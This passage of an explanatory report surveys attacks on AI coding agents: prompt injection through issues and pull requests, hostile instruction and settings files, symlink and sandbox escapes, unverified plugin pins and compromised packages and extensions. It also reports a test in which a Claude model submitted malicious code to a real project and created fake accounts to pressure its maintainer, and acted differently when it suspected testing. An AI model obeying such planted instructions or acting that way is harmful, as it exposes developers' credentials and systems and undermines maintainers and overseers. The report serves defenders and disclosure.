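All three companies paid rewards, and Fendley and colleagues report that Google fixed its flaw. As of April, none of the companies had issued a CVE or an advisory, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* (2026), so projects that had copied an affected version into their workflows might not have known to update.

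By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by an outsider's pull request from their own copy of a project. This protects many projects from attacks through a pull request title. But developers who want an agent to review outside contributions often need to choose a setting that makes the secrets available. Workflows that respond to issues can receive secrets without that setting, as Cline's did.

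### Attacks on the vendors' own repositories

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole pipeline secrets from the vendors' own repositories, where the agents ran in their default configurations.

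An issue posted in Anthropic's repository made Claude Code run the attacker's code and expose GitHub and Anthropic credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic released several patches before it catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-54316. SC Media reports that a later flaw let the agent send data out inside requests to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In Google's case, the developers had relied on shell command restrictions that failed, and the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

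Witts attributes the attacks on all three products, including Codex, to failed "trust handoffs". The flaw RyotaK found fits this description because the permission check trusted an app on the assumption that an administrator had already approved it.

These were demonstrations, but the exposure is hard to blame on careless customers, because the companies that make the agents were exposed in the same way and shipped similar defaults to everyone else.

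### IBM's test of a GitHub assistant

Most of the products above have public code. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) from IBM Research tested whether a proprietary assistant would do better, given the stricter reviews that companies usually require. They ran the test in 2025 in an isolated copy of the production system.

The assistant helped developers fix bugs. It started only when a developer with sufficient rights put a special tag on an issue. One group of agents then looked for the cause of the bug, and another could write a fix for the developer to approve.

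Anyone who could open an issue could attack the coding assistant. It compared the error described in the issue with the project's code, and when the two conflicted, it often relied on the issue's description. So an attacker could report an invented error and lead the assistant to recommend a harmful change. The assistant also explained in detail why an attack had failed, so an attacker could practise on a private project first.

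The researchers then reached the computers behind the assistant. The assistant could use only certain shell commands, but some of these could start other programs. From there the team opened a connection to an outside server and gained access to cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from one of its own trusted services. The team also found poorly isolated containers in a second test, on a platform for building agents.

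The assistant's developers had relied on the tag as a safeguard. They told the researchers that a user who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But, as in the Azure DevOps attack, the agent read text that people could not see. The researchers hid instructions in a link with no visible words, so the maintainer saw an ordinary bug report and unknowingly approved the hidden instructions.

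Fendley and colleagues describe another way to bypass such approval, in which an attacker changes the text after the maintainer has read it. Anthropic addresses this by ignoring late edits, but that does not protect against text hidden from the start.

The IBM team reported its findings to those responsible. Its test used openly available models from 2025. Newer models might resist some of the instructions, but the isolation would still be weak.

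### Separating secrets from untrusted text

Microsoft recommends a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". A workflow should never combine all three of these:

- processing untrusted text
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers damage such as altered code. Under its strictest version, a job that must read issues filed by strangers gets no secrets and no write access.

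Even this is difficult to apply fully. RyotaK points out that Claude Code Action needs a secret, its API key, to reach the model. Cline's job had no publishing keys and could not change the code, but it shared a cache with a job that had both the keys and permission to publish. Developers therefore have to separate everything that one job can leave for another, including caches.

An agent without write access can't label an issue or post a reply. A separate job could do that for it, but the job must treat the agent's answer as untrusted, or it will have the same flaw as Google's and GitHub's example workflows.

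Isbarov and colleagues measured what several defences cost. They ran real workflows in temporary GitHub projects, with five harmless review tasks and nine attacks through pull requests:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Do not leave the GitHub token in the runner's copy of the project | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
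| Remove text files that can hold instructions for agents | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Combine the three defences above | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Also refuse contributions from unknown authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge changes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

Keeping the GitHub token out of the project copy had no drawbacks, so there is little reason not to do it. The remaining attacks stopped only when the agent refused to review work by unknown contributors, which is what many open-source projects most want help with.

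Some attacks needed no secrets. Four of the nine attacks persuaded the agent to overlook a security flaw in the proposed code. Stopping the agent from merging changes did not help, because a maintainer could still rely on its favourable review. Another attack ran up the project's bill for using the model.

Five tasks are too few to estimate the cost for a typical project. The attacks are also specific examples, and their success depended on the model and on where the instructions appeared. Instructions in the text of issues and pull requests failed against all three Claude models tested and against GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, except in the attack on the bill, which the researchers counted separately. But Khan's issue title worked every time on Claude Opus 4.5. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and they calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success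 rate of up to 43%.

A project can instead require a maintainer to approve each run. This blocks an attack only if the maintainer refuses the run, and the maintainer may not be able to see the text that the agent will read.

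## Coding agents that trust files in a project

When a coding agent starts on a developer's computer, it loads files from the project folder. Some contain instructions for the model on how to work on the project, and others set which programs the harness starts and which actions it allows. Developers often download projects from people they don't know, so a stranger may have written both kinds of file.

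### Instruction files and settings files

Instruction files, which some products call rules files, contain ordinary text for the model, such as which tests to run before finishing a task. AGENTS.md is a common format that Codex, Cursor and other agents read. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it also reads AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). The harness adds the file's text to the model's input, but an attacker who writes such a file still has to get the model to follow it.

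Settings files control the harness. They can list MCP servers to start, name tools the agent may use without asking, or change the address where the harness sends the model's input. They can also define hooks, which are commands the harness runs at set moments, such as the start of a session. A hostile settings file can therefore run an attacker's program before the model receives any text.

Criminals already use settings files to attack developers. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes one from a supposed coding challenge that someone submitted to Google's VirusTotal service on 19 March 2026. When a developer opened the project folder in an editor, the file would download and run hidden code. Antivirus programs missed it for several days. Google linked it to a known group of attackers and found similarities with campaigns that lure IT workers with technical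 tests and are often attributed to North Korea.

According to a post on the developer site CoderLegion, a worm that spread through software packages in May 2026 also used these files. It added itself to the startup settings of the VS Code editor and Claude Code so that it would run again in later sessions.

### The Takedown study

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, September 2025) was the first systematic comparison of how coding agents handle such files. It examined eight widely used agents, while the earlier studies it lists covered at most two each. Four of the eight were VS Code extensions, and the other four were standalone programs or part of their vendors' own editors. The researchers, at KAIST in South Korea, withheld the product names because vendors were still handling the team's reports.

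Researchers recorded the messages between each agent and its model, and studied the agent's source code or reverse-engineered the program. They found 15 security issues. Some came from loose rules, such as letting the agent work on files outside the project, and others from programming mistakes.

The researchers could combine these issues to run any command in five of the eight agents. In four of those five, they could also steal files from elsewhere on the computer. The attacks worked with the default settings and required no approval from the user.

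Attackers could exploit all eight agents through instruction files, and only one product notified the user when it loaded them. Even file names could carry instructions, because agents list a folder's contents to navigate. In five products, this worked only after the user took some further action.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls a whole project folder is already in a strong position, because the project's code could be malicious too. But an attacker may need to control only one part, such as a third-party module in an otherwise legitimate project.

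Without the product names, outsiders cannot tell which of the 15 issues vendors have since fixed. Fixes are easier to track for published flaws in named products.

### Flaws in Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found a vulnerability, CVE-2025-53773, in GitHub Copilot's agent mode. The agent could change project files without asking, including a settings file that could turn off approval prompts. Hostile text in a web page or code could lead the agent to turn off those prompts and then run commands without approval.

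Aim Security discovered CVE-2025-54135 in Cursor. Cursor required the user's approval before the agent changed an existing MCP settings file, but not before it created one. In a project without such a file, a hostile message could make the agent create one, and Cursor would then run the program named in it.

A downloaded project could exploit the Claude Code flaw CVE-2025-59536 without prompt injection. The project's settings could list an MCP server and approve it in advance, and Claude Code would then start the server before the user had answered the prompt asking whether to trust the folder. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes this flaw and a related one that exposed users' API keys.

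| Product | Who supplied the settings | Did the model have to follow an injection? | What the settings did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent | Yes | Turned off approval prompts |
| Cursor | The agent | Yes | Started an attacker's program as an MCP server |
| Claude Code | The project's author | No | Started an attacker's program before the trust prompt |

Cursor appeared in 2023, and Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code in early 2025. Microsoft said in July 2025 that 20 million people had used GitHub Copilot, though many had never used agent mode. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw 44 days after Rehberger's report, and Cursor released its fix after 22 days. The Claude Code flaw entered the public CVE catalogue on 3 October 2025, and the researchers published the details in February 2026. OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook* gives its severity as 8.7 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation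 as of 5 November 2026. The Copilot and Cursor attacks were also demonstrations by researchers.

All three flaws arose because a file inside the project set the agent's permissions. Copilot and Cursor could write that file themselves, and a stranger could supply it to Claude Code.

Fixing one unsafe project setting does not fix the others. In January 2026 Anthropic catalogued CVE-2026-21852, which let a project's settings redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server. In March it catalogued another flaw that let a project's settings skip the trust prompt. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* argues that each patch fixed only the reported setting, and that Anthropic never reviewed the practice of accepting such settings from a project.

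### Writing outside the project

One remedy is to keep sensitive settings outside the project folder, but this works only if the agent cannot write there. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a way around this write restriction that worked in six agents: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf.

The attack relied on a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. A hostile project contained a link that looked like a local settings file but pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. When the agent followed the project's instructions to edit the settings file, it changed the sensitive file instead. Amazon Q and Windsurf made the change before the user could approve or reject it, and Augment did not ask for approval.

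Wiz reported the problem to the vendors in February and March 2026. Google, Amazon and Cursor fixed it within 83 to 98 days. By July, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not announced a fix. Anthropic rejected the report.

Sandboxes can have a similar gap. In July 2026 Pillar Security published escapes from the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to the website Hyrax, the agent wrote a file inside the sandbox that a program outside later trusted, and none of the attacks broke the sandbox itself.

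### An AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package on a customer's computer. *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file was aimed at Codex and looked like routine engineering notes, and nobody knows how it got there. This was an attempted attack on a real user, but it was blocked before any code ran.

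A web page may have put the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save files there without asking by default, although they show a notification. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a downloaded text file. Forever Security reproduced this method with its own web page, which shows that the method works but not that the attacker used it.

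The user must also start an agent in that folder. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex ignores AGENTS.md files in untrusted folders, but treats Downloads as trusted if the user has already worked in it. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run agents in Downloads. These customers are companies, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all developers do this.

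The company then tested the attacker's file on an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malware. The file first led Codex to change its own settings, which apply to the whole computer. The harness would then run the attacker's command in later sessions without a second injection, whatever folder the user opened.

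The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped, since Codex refused a short request to install the package.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file that presented a change of server address as routine company setup. In about half of the attempts, Claude Code made the change and sent the user's login token to the researchers' server. The two rates do not show how much safer Claude Code is, because the files and their goals differed. The figures come from Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents.

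It is unclear what the real package would have done to the customer. David reports that the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file used a macOS program to start the installation.

Forever Security says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow these files. This goes too far, because a harness could ignore instruction files in Downloads or stop the agent from changing its own settings.

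### llms.txt files on company websites

Agents also take instructions from files outside the user's computer. Many companies publish an llms.txt file, a short guide to their software for AI agents, on their websites. The guide often includes installation steps. If it names a package that does not exist, anyone can register that name and supply the code that agents will install.

Researchers at the Israeli startup Pandex looked for such mistakes on the websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. They scanned 6,214 domains and found 8,265 guidance files, of which 120 pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes these results.

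Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 files and 237 outdated or incorrect references to packages. The different file count may be a typo. The other two figures measure different things, since one file can contain several bad references and a package that has moved may still have an owner.

The researchers registered a few of the free names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. The first response came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. Within an hour, one had come from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation. Schneier on Security reports that these included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

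This was a test, but the agents belonged to real companies that had not agreed to take part. The team also found one case where someone had already used the same trick to distribute real malware. The companies' own guides sent agents to names that anyone could claim, so neither the researchers nor that attacker had to break into a website.

### How common risky settings are

Honest developers also share settings that would make an attack easier. Kapner and colleagues scanned 3,171 public GitHub projects in September 2026. Of these, 511 were collections of skills, and 2,660 combined at least two kinds of component, such as skills, MCP settings and hooks.

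The study counted two kinds of security exposure. A project could name an MCP package without pinning its version. Or it could approve a broad range of commands in advance, either in its settings or in a skill. The results for the 2,660 setups were:

- MCP package without a fixed version: 260 setups (9.8%)
- Broad approval in a skill: 101 (3.8%)
- Broad approval in the settings: 67 (2.5%)
- At least one of these: 409 (15.4%).

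Many setups did not use MCP at all. Among the 1,063 that had MCP settings, 24.5% named a package without fixing its version.

The study can't show how often instruction files are dangerous, because its rates describe what the files contain and don't measure what happens when an agent runs with them. Its sample also favours projects that advertise their use of agents, and it leaves out 1,633 projects that contained only instruction files.

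Even experts can misread these settings. The scanner first counted one type of approval for a file-search program as permission to run any command, because that program can start others. According to Claude Code's documentation, the approval does not cover starting other programs. The team's second program, written to check the scanner, had made the same mistake. Correcting it removed 62 findings.

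### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ask users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. Anthropic holds that a user who agrees has accepted all of the project's settings. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because Claude Code ran a program from the project before the user answered, but running the same program after the user agrees is intended behaviour.

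In May 2026 Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, challenged this position. It found that the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Copilot all start a project's MCP servers once the user accepts the trust prompt. These servers run with the user's full permissions and can read files anywhere on the computer.

The prompts gave users different amounts of information. Gemini CLI listed the MCP servers by name, and Cursor warned about MCP without listing them. Claude Code and Copilot asked only a general question about trust. All four preselected the answer that trusts the folder, so users could accept by pressing Enter. An earlier version of Claude Code had warned about MCP servers and let the user trust the folder without starting them, but Anthropic removed this option.

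Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where to draw the line, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't mention. It also points out that Anthropic shows a separate warning, with refusal preselected, when a project tries to turn off approval prompts. Starting an unknown program is at least as dangerous but gets no such warning. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the separate warning is an additional layer of defence.

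A related dispute is over how long trust should last. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a project that is harmless when the user first trusts it. Someone later changes its settings to run a new command, and the agent runs it without asking again the next time the user opens the project. Mindgard reported this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026, and all three vendors closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a security flaw.

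Anthropic said that users should check changes through normal code review. OpenAI added that repeated prompts could cause approval fatigue. Mindgard replies that the people who can edit a project change over time, and that a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a large update. It adds that extra prompts would be rare because settings rarely change. Cursor fixed a similar flaw in 13 days in 2025, and VS Code asks again when an MCP server's settings change. These examples weaken the claim that new prompts would be impractical, at least for settings files. Developers revise instruction files more often, so prompting for every change to those would be more of a nuisance.

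The symbolic-link attack raised doubts about whether users can rely on the approval prompt. In Wiz's test, Claude Code's model identified the file as a link to a sensitive one, but the prompt showed only the harmless local name. Anthropic answered that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. It later said it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. But Wiz lists the newer version 2.1.42 as affected, so the warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested.

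The vendors' position is reasonable when a developer intends to run the project anyway. Running its tests or installation script executes a stranger's code too, and a better prompt from the agent would not make that safe. But people also open projects just to read them or to ask an agent what they do, and may not expect this to start a program.

The argument that users consent by agreeing to trust a folder fails in automated pipelines, where Claude Code shows no trust prompt. In a test on its own project, Adversa AI used an MCP settings file to make the official Claude Code Action run a program that sent the pipeline's secrets to an outside server.

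## Compromised packages, plugins and editor extensions

Developers have less reason to suspect a well-known product in their editor's own marketplace than a stranger's project. On 29 October 2026 an attacker put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Extensions are ordinary programs, and these ran the attacker's code when the editor started, so the attacker did not have to deceive a model.

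### From a supplier's key to Cursor's marketplace

Cursor is a modified version of Microsoft's VS Code and runs the same kind of extensions. Its marketplace takes them from Open VSX, a public registry that the Eclipse Foundation runs, and delivers cached copies to users.

The breach began at Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for other businesses. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes how it spread:

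1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area where it shared traces, which are records of coding-agent sessions. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the traces.
2. A few traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor used for its own work.
3. Those services held archived source code, support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to Cursor's support team.
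4. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker write to the marketplace's cache, and the attacker put the malicious extension there.

The key in the first step could only read data, so on its own it could not have changed anything in the marketplace. It was dangerous because of the traces, which can include anything the agent read during a session, such as a password in a settings file. Cursor says that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had credentials exposed this way, but an attacker needs only one working credential. Most of the traces came from 2025. If the useful credentials did too, they had stayed valid for many months.

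Fireworks had more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered one breach on 6 October and suffered another on 23 and 24 October, when intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider. Cursor does not say which breach exposed its key. If it was the first, the attack on Cursor's users came 23 days after Fireworks discovered the breach.

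*Fireworks AI Breach* (Marc David, 2026) reports that two other companies traced incidents to Fireworks. Notion found that the exposed data included conversations with its AI assistant. At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. Monitoring often misses this kind of intrusion because the login is genuine.

### Eleven hours of exposure

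The malicious extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese version of its first notice, says the attacker tampered with the Windows and macOS copies of two versions. The attacker's code came before the genuine code in the same file, so the extension may well have seemed to work normally.

On an affected computer, the extension did the following:

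- It sent the attacker details such as the user's name, the computer's address and the names of environment variables.
- It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the computer remotely.
- It installed a script that kept trying to open a connection through which the attacker could log in.

The last step mostly failed because it required remote login to be on, and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to turn it on. Cursor also mentions a mistake in the attacker's code. It concludes that the attacker could not have logged in to most of these machines, but it still told affected users to replace every credential accessible from the computer.

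The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that by 30 October researchers had seen no further malware delivered through the backdoor. Environment variable names are less useful to an attacker than their values, but the names can show which cloud services a developer uses and which machines are worth returning to.

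Cursor's estimate of 5,000 users is an upper limit because it covers everyone who requested the affected versions that day. Cursor has not published a number of confirmed infections. Some of these users may not have chosen to install the malicious version, since an editor set to update extensions automatically could have installed it.

Cursor removed the extension, took the whole marketplace offline and had the attacker's server shut down. It then checked the other extensions, rebuilt the marketplace and began notifying users on 30 October. Anthropic published a clean release with a higher version number. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked it. By then the company had begun replacing credentials across its systems, and it later moved all its work away from Fireworks.

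Cursor's account describes detecting the intruder and starting to replace credentials before it describes the malicious extension, but it doesn't give a date for the detection. If events happened in that order, the attacker used a credential that Cursor had not yet revoked, as happened at Cline.

### Which checks could have stopped it

Cursor could have limited the key to work only from Fireworks' own network, a type of restriction it has since added for its service providers where possible. It could also have scanned the traces for credentials before sharing them. Both are standard precautions, and either could have stopped the attack before it reached the marketplace.

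According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), the Open VSX registry announced automatic scans of new extensions at publication after an earlier incident involving publishers' keys. Those scans would not have caught the malicious extension, because the attacker added it between the registry and the user, so it never passed through Open VSX.

Cursor could have caught the change by checking each download against a signature from the publisher. A fingerprint stored in Cursor's cache would have been weaker protection, because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the fingerprint.

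Users could also have avoided the extension by waiting a day before installing updates, since Cursor removed it within 11 hours, though waiting delays security fixes too.

Malicious extensions had reached Cursor users before. Snyk's *Cursor IDE Malware Extension Compromise in $500k Crypto Heist* (2025) covers a cryptocurrency theft, reported in July 2025, that involved one. In 2026, by contrast, the extension carried the name of a genuine product and came from a place where users could reasonably expect to find the real one.

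### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents have their own add-ons, called plugins, which can bundle skills, commands, scripts and MCP servers. Red Hat (2026) points out that everything in a Claude Code plugin runs with the user's full permissions. A skill may start a command, which starts a script, which contacts a server, even though the user approved only the installation.

Careful marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed version. A version number is a weak pin because someone who controls the storage can put different code under the same number. Marketplaces for agent plugins can instead use a commit hash, a 40-character identifier that the version-control system Git calculates from the code and its history. Different code should have a different hash, so a reviewer can approve one commit and expect users to receive that code.

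In May 2026 the security company AIR found that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit but never checked which code they received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git return different code for the same request. The agent would install that code and still report the reviewed version. AIR published the findings in *Plugin4Shell* on 17 September.

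The repair is small. After downloading a plugin, the agent must calculate which commit it has and stop if it doesn't match the pin. AIR told all four vendors in June, and they responded differently:

| Agent | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Still none found on 27 September |
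| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product | Google confirmed this on 4 August |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages. Codex's changelog mentioned the new check, but the release notes for the fixed Claude Code version did not. GitHub's documentation still described pinned plugins as protected against later changes to the repository. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE and none of the vendors had published an advisory, so companies that rely on such notices to decide when to update would not have received one.

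The attacker must control the plugin's repository, for example as its author, through a stolen account or after the project changes hands. AIR's earlier research suggests that this is realistic, since it describes 925 skills, already in use by 134,000 agents, that could be hijacked through their repositories. The victim must also have the plugin or install it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that the researchers call the attack "zero-click" because it needs no action from the victim once the plugin is installed.

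AIR also says that millions of agents were vulnerable, which probably overstates the danger. It reports that a marketplace can block the version of the attack that works on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which implies that plugins already on GitHub were not exposed in those three products. The figure therefore seems to count everyone who uses the agents, and the number with a vulnerable plugin may be much smaller.

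AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell was the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem is also doubtful, because attackers had already spread malicious skills and MCP packages. AIR sells a vetted marketplace, which it says was unaffected.

Many plugins are not pinned to a specific version. Red Hat describes a method of sharing Claude Code plugins in which every new installation fetches whatever the repository currently contains. A malicious change would therefore reach everyone who installed the plugin afterwards. Checking a plugin's hash protects users only if the marketplace recorded one.

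### Compromised packages for building agents

Developers who build their own agents install packages too, and attackers have added credential stealers to several of them.

In November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Agent-framework is Microsoft's official package for installing its Agent Framework. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the malware targeted credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions. A build pipeline is likely to hold these credentials.

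Malicious code in a Python package often runs only when a program uses the package. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) describes malware that ran every time Python started, so installing the package was enough to expose a user. SafeDep also found a maintainer account created the same day. If registries required a second person to approve releases from new maintainers, this kind of attack would be harder.

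The malware collected stored passwords and also requested temporary tokens from Azure and GitHub in the name of the job it was running in. Such tokens, which Cline adopted after its own breach, prevent an attacker from stealing a key and using it weeks later, but malware inside the job can request them just as the job can. The publishing job should therefore not install packages it doesn't need.

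Temporary tokens also depend on the registry identifying the right project. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in npm's version of the system involving slugs, the short names that identify a project in a web address. The affected packages had about 10 million downloads.

Two similar compromises came earlier in the year. In March attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use models from many companies, on PyPI. In June attackers compromised the npm packages of Mastra, a framework for building agents in JavaScript and TypeScript. Antipov (2026) covered the June attack for the Russian security site SecurityLab on 19 June in *Никто не ждал подвоха от официального пакета. Теперь разработчикам советуют спасать криптокошельки*. According to the headline, the malicious code came with an official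 package and developers should now rescue their cryptocurrency wallets.

Developers can protect themselves from such releases by recording the exact version and hash of every package and installing only those. They remain exposed when they update, so many also wait a few days before accepting a new release. The delay can give others time to find malicious code. According to Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026), security companies had publicly identified both malicious versions of Microsoft's package by 17 November.

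### Agents as tools, installers and attackers

In the cases above, the attacker targeted the agent product or framework. Its popularity gave the attacker a way to reach developers, but the malware did not need an agent to work.

Malware can also use an agent already on the victim's computer. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. The malicious code looked for installed coding agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and told them to search the computer for files that might contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. It started the agents with approval prompts turned off, so they could act without asking the user.

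This let the attackers describe part of the search in ordinary language and leave the details to the agent. An antivirus program looking for known malicious code has less to recognise, and a coding agent reading a developer's files looks normal. Several older precautions would have helped. Developers can turn off the scripts that npm runs during installation, one of which started the malware. They can also keep keys in a password manager or on a hardware device, where a search of their files will not find them.

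Agents can install malicious packages even when no malware prompts them to. A model sometimes suggests a plausible package name that does not exist, and an attacker can register that name and wait for an agent to install it. Pandex found unregistered names in companies' llms.txt files, which created the same opportunity, although there the mistake was in a document the agent trusted.

A similar mistake has occurred in code editors without a model being involved. Koi found that Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae recommended extensions that were missing from Open VSX. According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, the editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommendations but used a different registry. Anyone could claim the missing publishers' names on Open VSX and offer malicious extensions under them.

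Koi reported this on 23 and 24 November 2025. Cursor fixed it by 1 December, while Google twice declined to act before releasing a partial fix on 26 December. Windsurf never replied, according to Cyber Security News. The Eclipse Foundation worked with Koi to check the remaining names, which protected users of all four editors regardless of how their vendors responded.

A company can prevent most such installations by letting its developers and agents install only from an internal collection of approved packages. The agent or its user must check who published a package and whether it is the one the project needs, because checking only that it exists does not rule out a package published by an attacker.

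Agents have also been the source of malicious code. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model was no less likely to attack, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, so their better results may not fully carry over to real use.

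The test ran with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off, so it does not show how often the released product would do this. Blocking internet access would have kept the code from reaching the real project. Maintainers usually protect their projects by having someone they trust review every contribution. That is harder when one agent can write the code, answer questions about it and pose as several supporters.

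### What agents change

Most of these attacks would have worked on developers who never used an agent. The attacker in the Cursor case relied on stolen credentials, and automatic updates have distributed malicious software for years. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) nevertheless recommends treating coding agents as untrusted code, because they inherit the developer's permissions and can act with little review.

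Agents shorten the time available to notice a problem. Pandex's test packages reached their first machine within minutes. A malicious package may stay online for only a few hours, but that is long enough if agents install packages all day. This makes a waiting period before installing new releases more valuable, since even quick malware detection takes time.

An agent may also skip checks that a developer might make, such as noticing that a package's name looks odd or that its publisher is new. If the agent needs a package halfway through a task, it may install one and continue, and the user sees only the finished work. Developers' own checks are limited, though, because they rarely read the packages they install, and one package often brings in dozens of others that nobody chose individually. A harness that compared every new package with an approved list would be more consistent than most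 people.

The increase in exposed credentials is better documented. Malware that reaches a coding agent can often get the developer's credentials for several services. The Cursor breach involved a less obvious risk, since some of those credentials were also in agent traces stored by another company. Replacing a key on the developer's computer leaves the old copies in the traces, and they remain usable unless someone revokes the old key.

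## Frameworks for building agents

A finished coding agent such as Claude Code comes with a harness, tools, and rules about when to ask for approval. An agent framework supplies only the parts, such as connections to models, code for the agent loop, and ready-made tools for searching a database. The developer assembles them, chooses the tools and permissions, and decides whether anything runs in a sandbox. Two companies using the same framework can therefore face very different risks.

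LangChain, released in October 2022, is a library for programmers. Langflow, which followed in 2023, is a server program that lets people build agents by connecting blocks on a web page. IBM handles reports of flaws in Langflow. An attacker can usually reach a flaw in LangChain only through an application built with it, but can attack a Langflow server directly if it is open to the internet.

### Where the framework's responsibility ends

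LangChain's *Security policy* says developers should assume that a model may use any permission it holds. For example, if an agent's database login allows it to delete data, they should assume it may do so. LangChain recommends containers and read-only logins, preferably together.

LangChain applies the same division when outsiders report flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure* excludes problems that affect LangChain users "without a LangChain-controlled vulnerability". LangChain says the current reward programme for its open-source code also generally excludes findings that appear only in deliberately insecure setups.

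Under these rules, a company is at fault if it gives a support agent a login that can erase customer records and a hostile message causes the agent to erase them, while LangChain is at fault if its own code reveals the login to an attacker. A malicious release, such as those of LiteLLM, can harm even a company that has chosen its permissions carefully.

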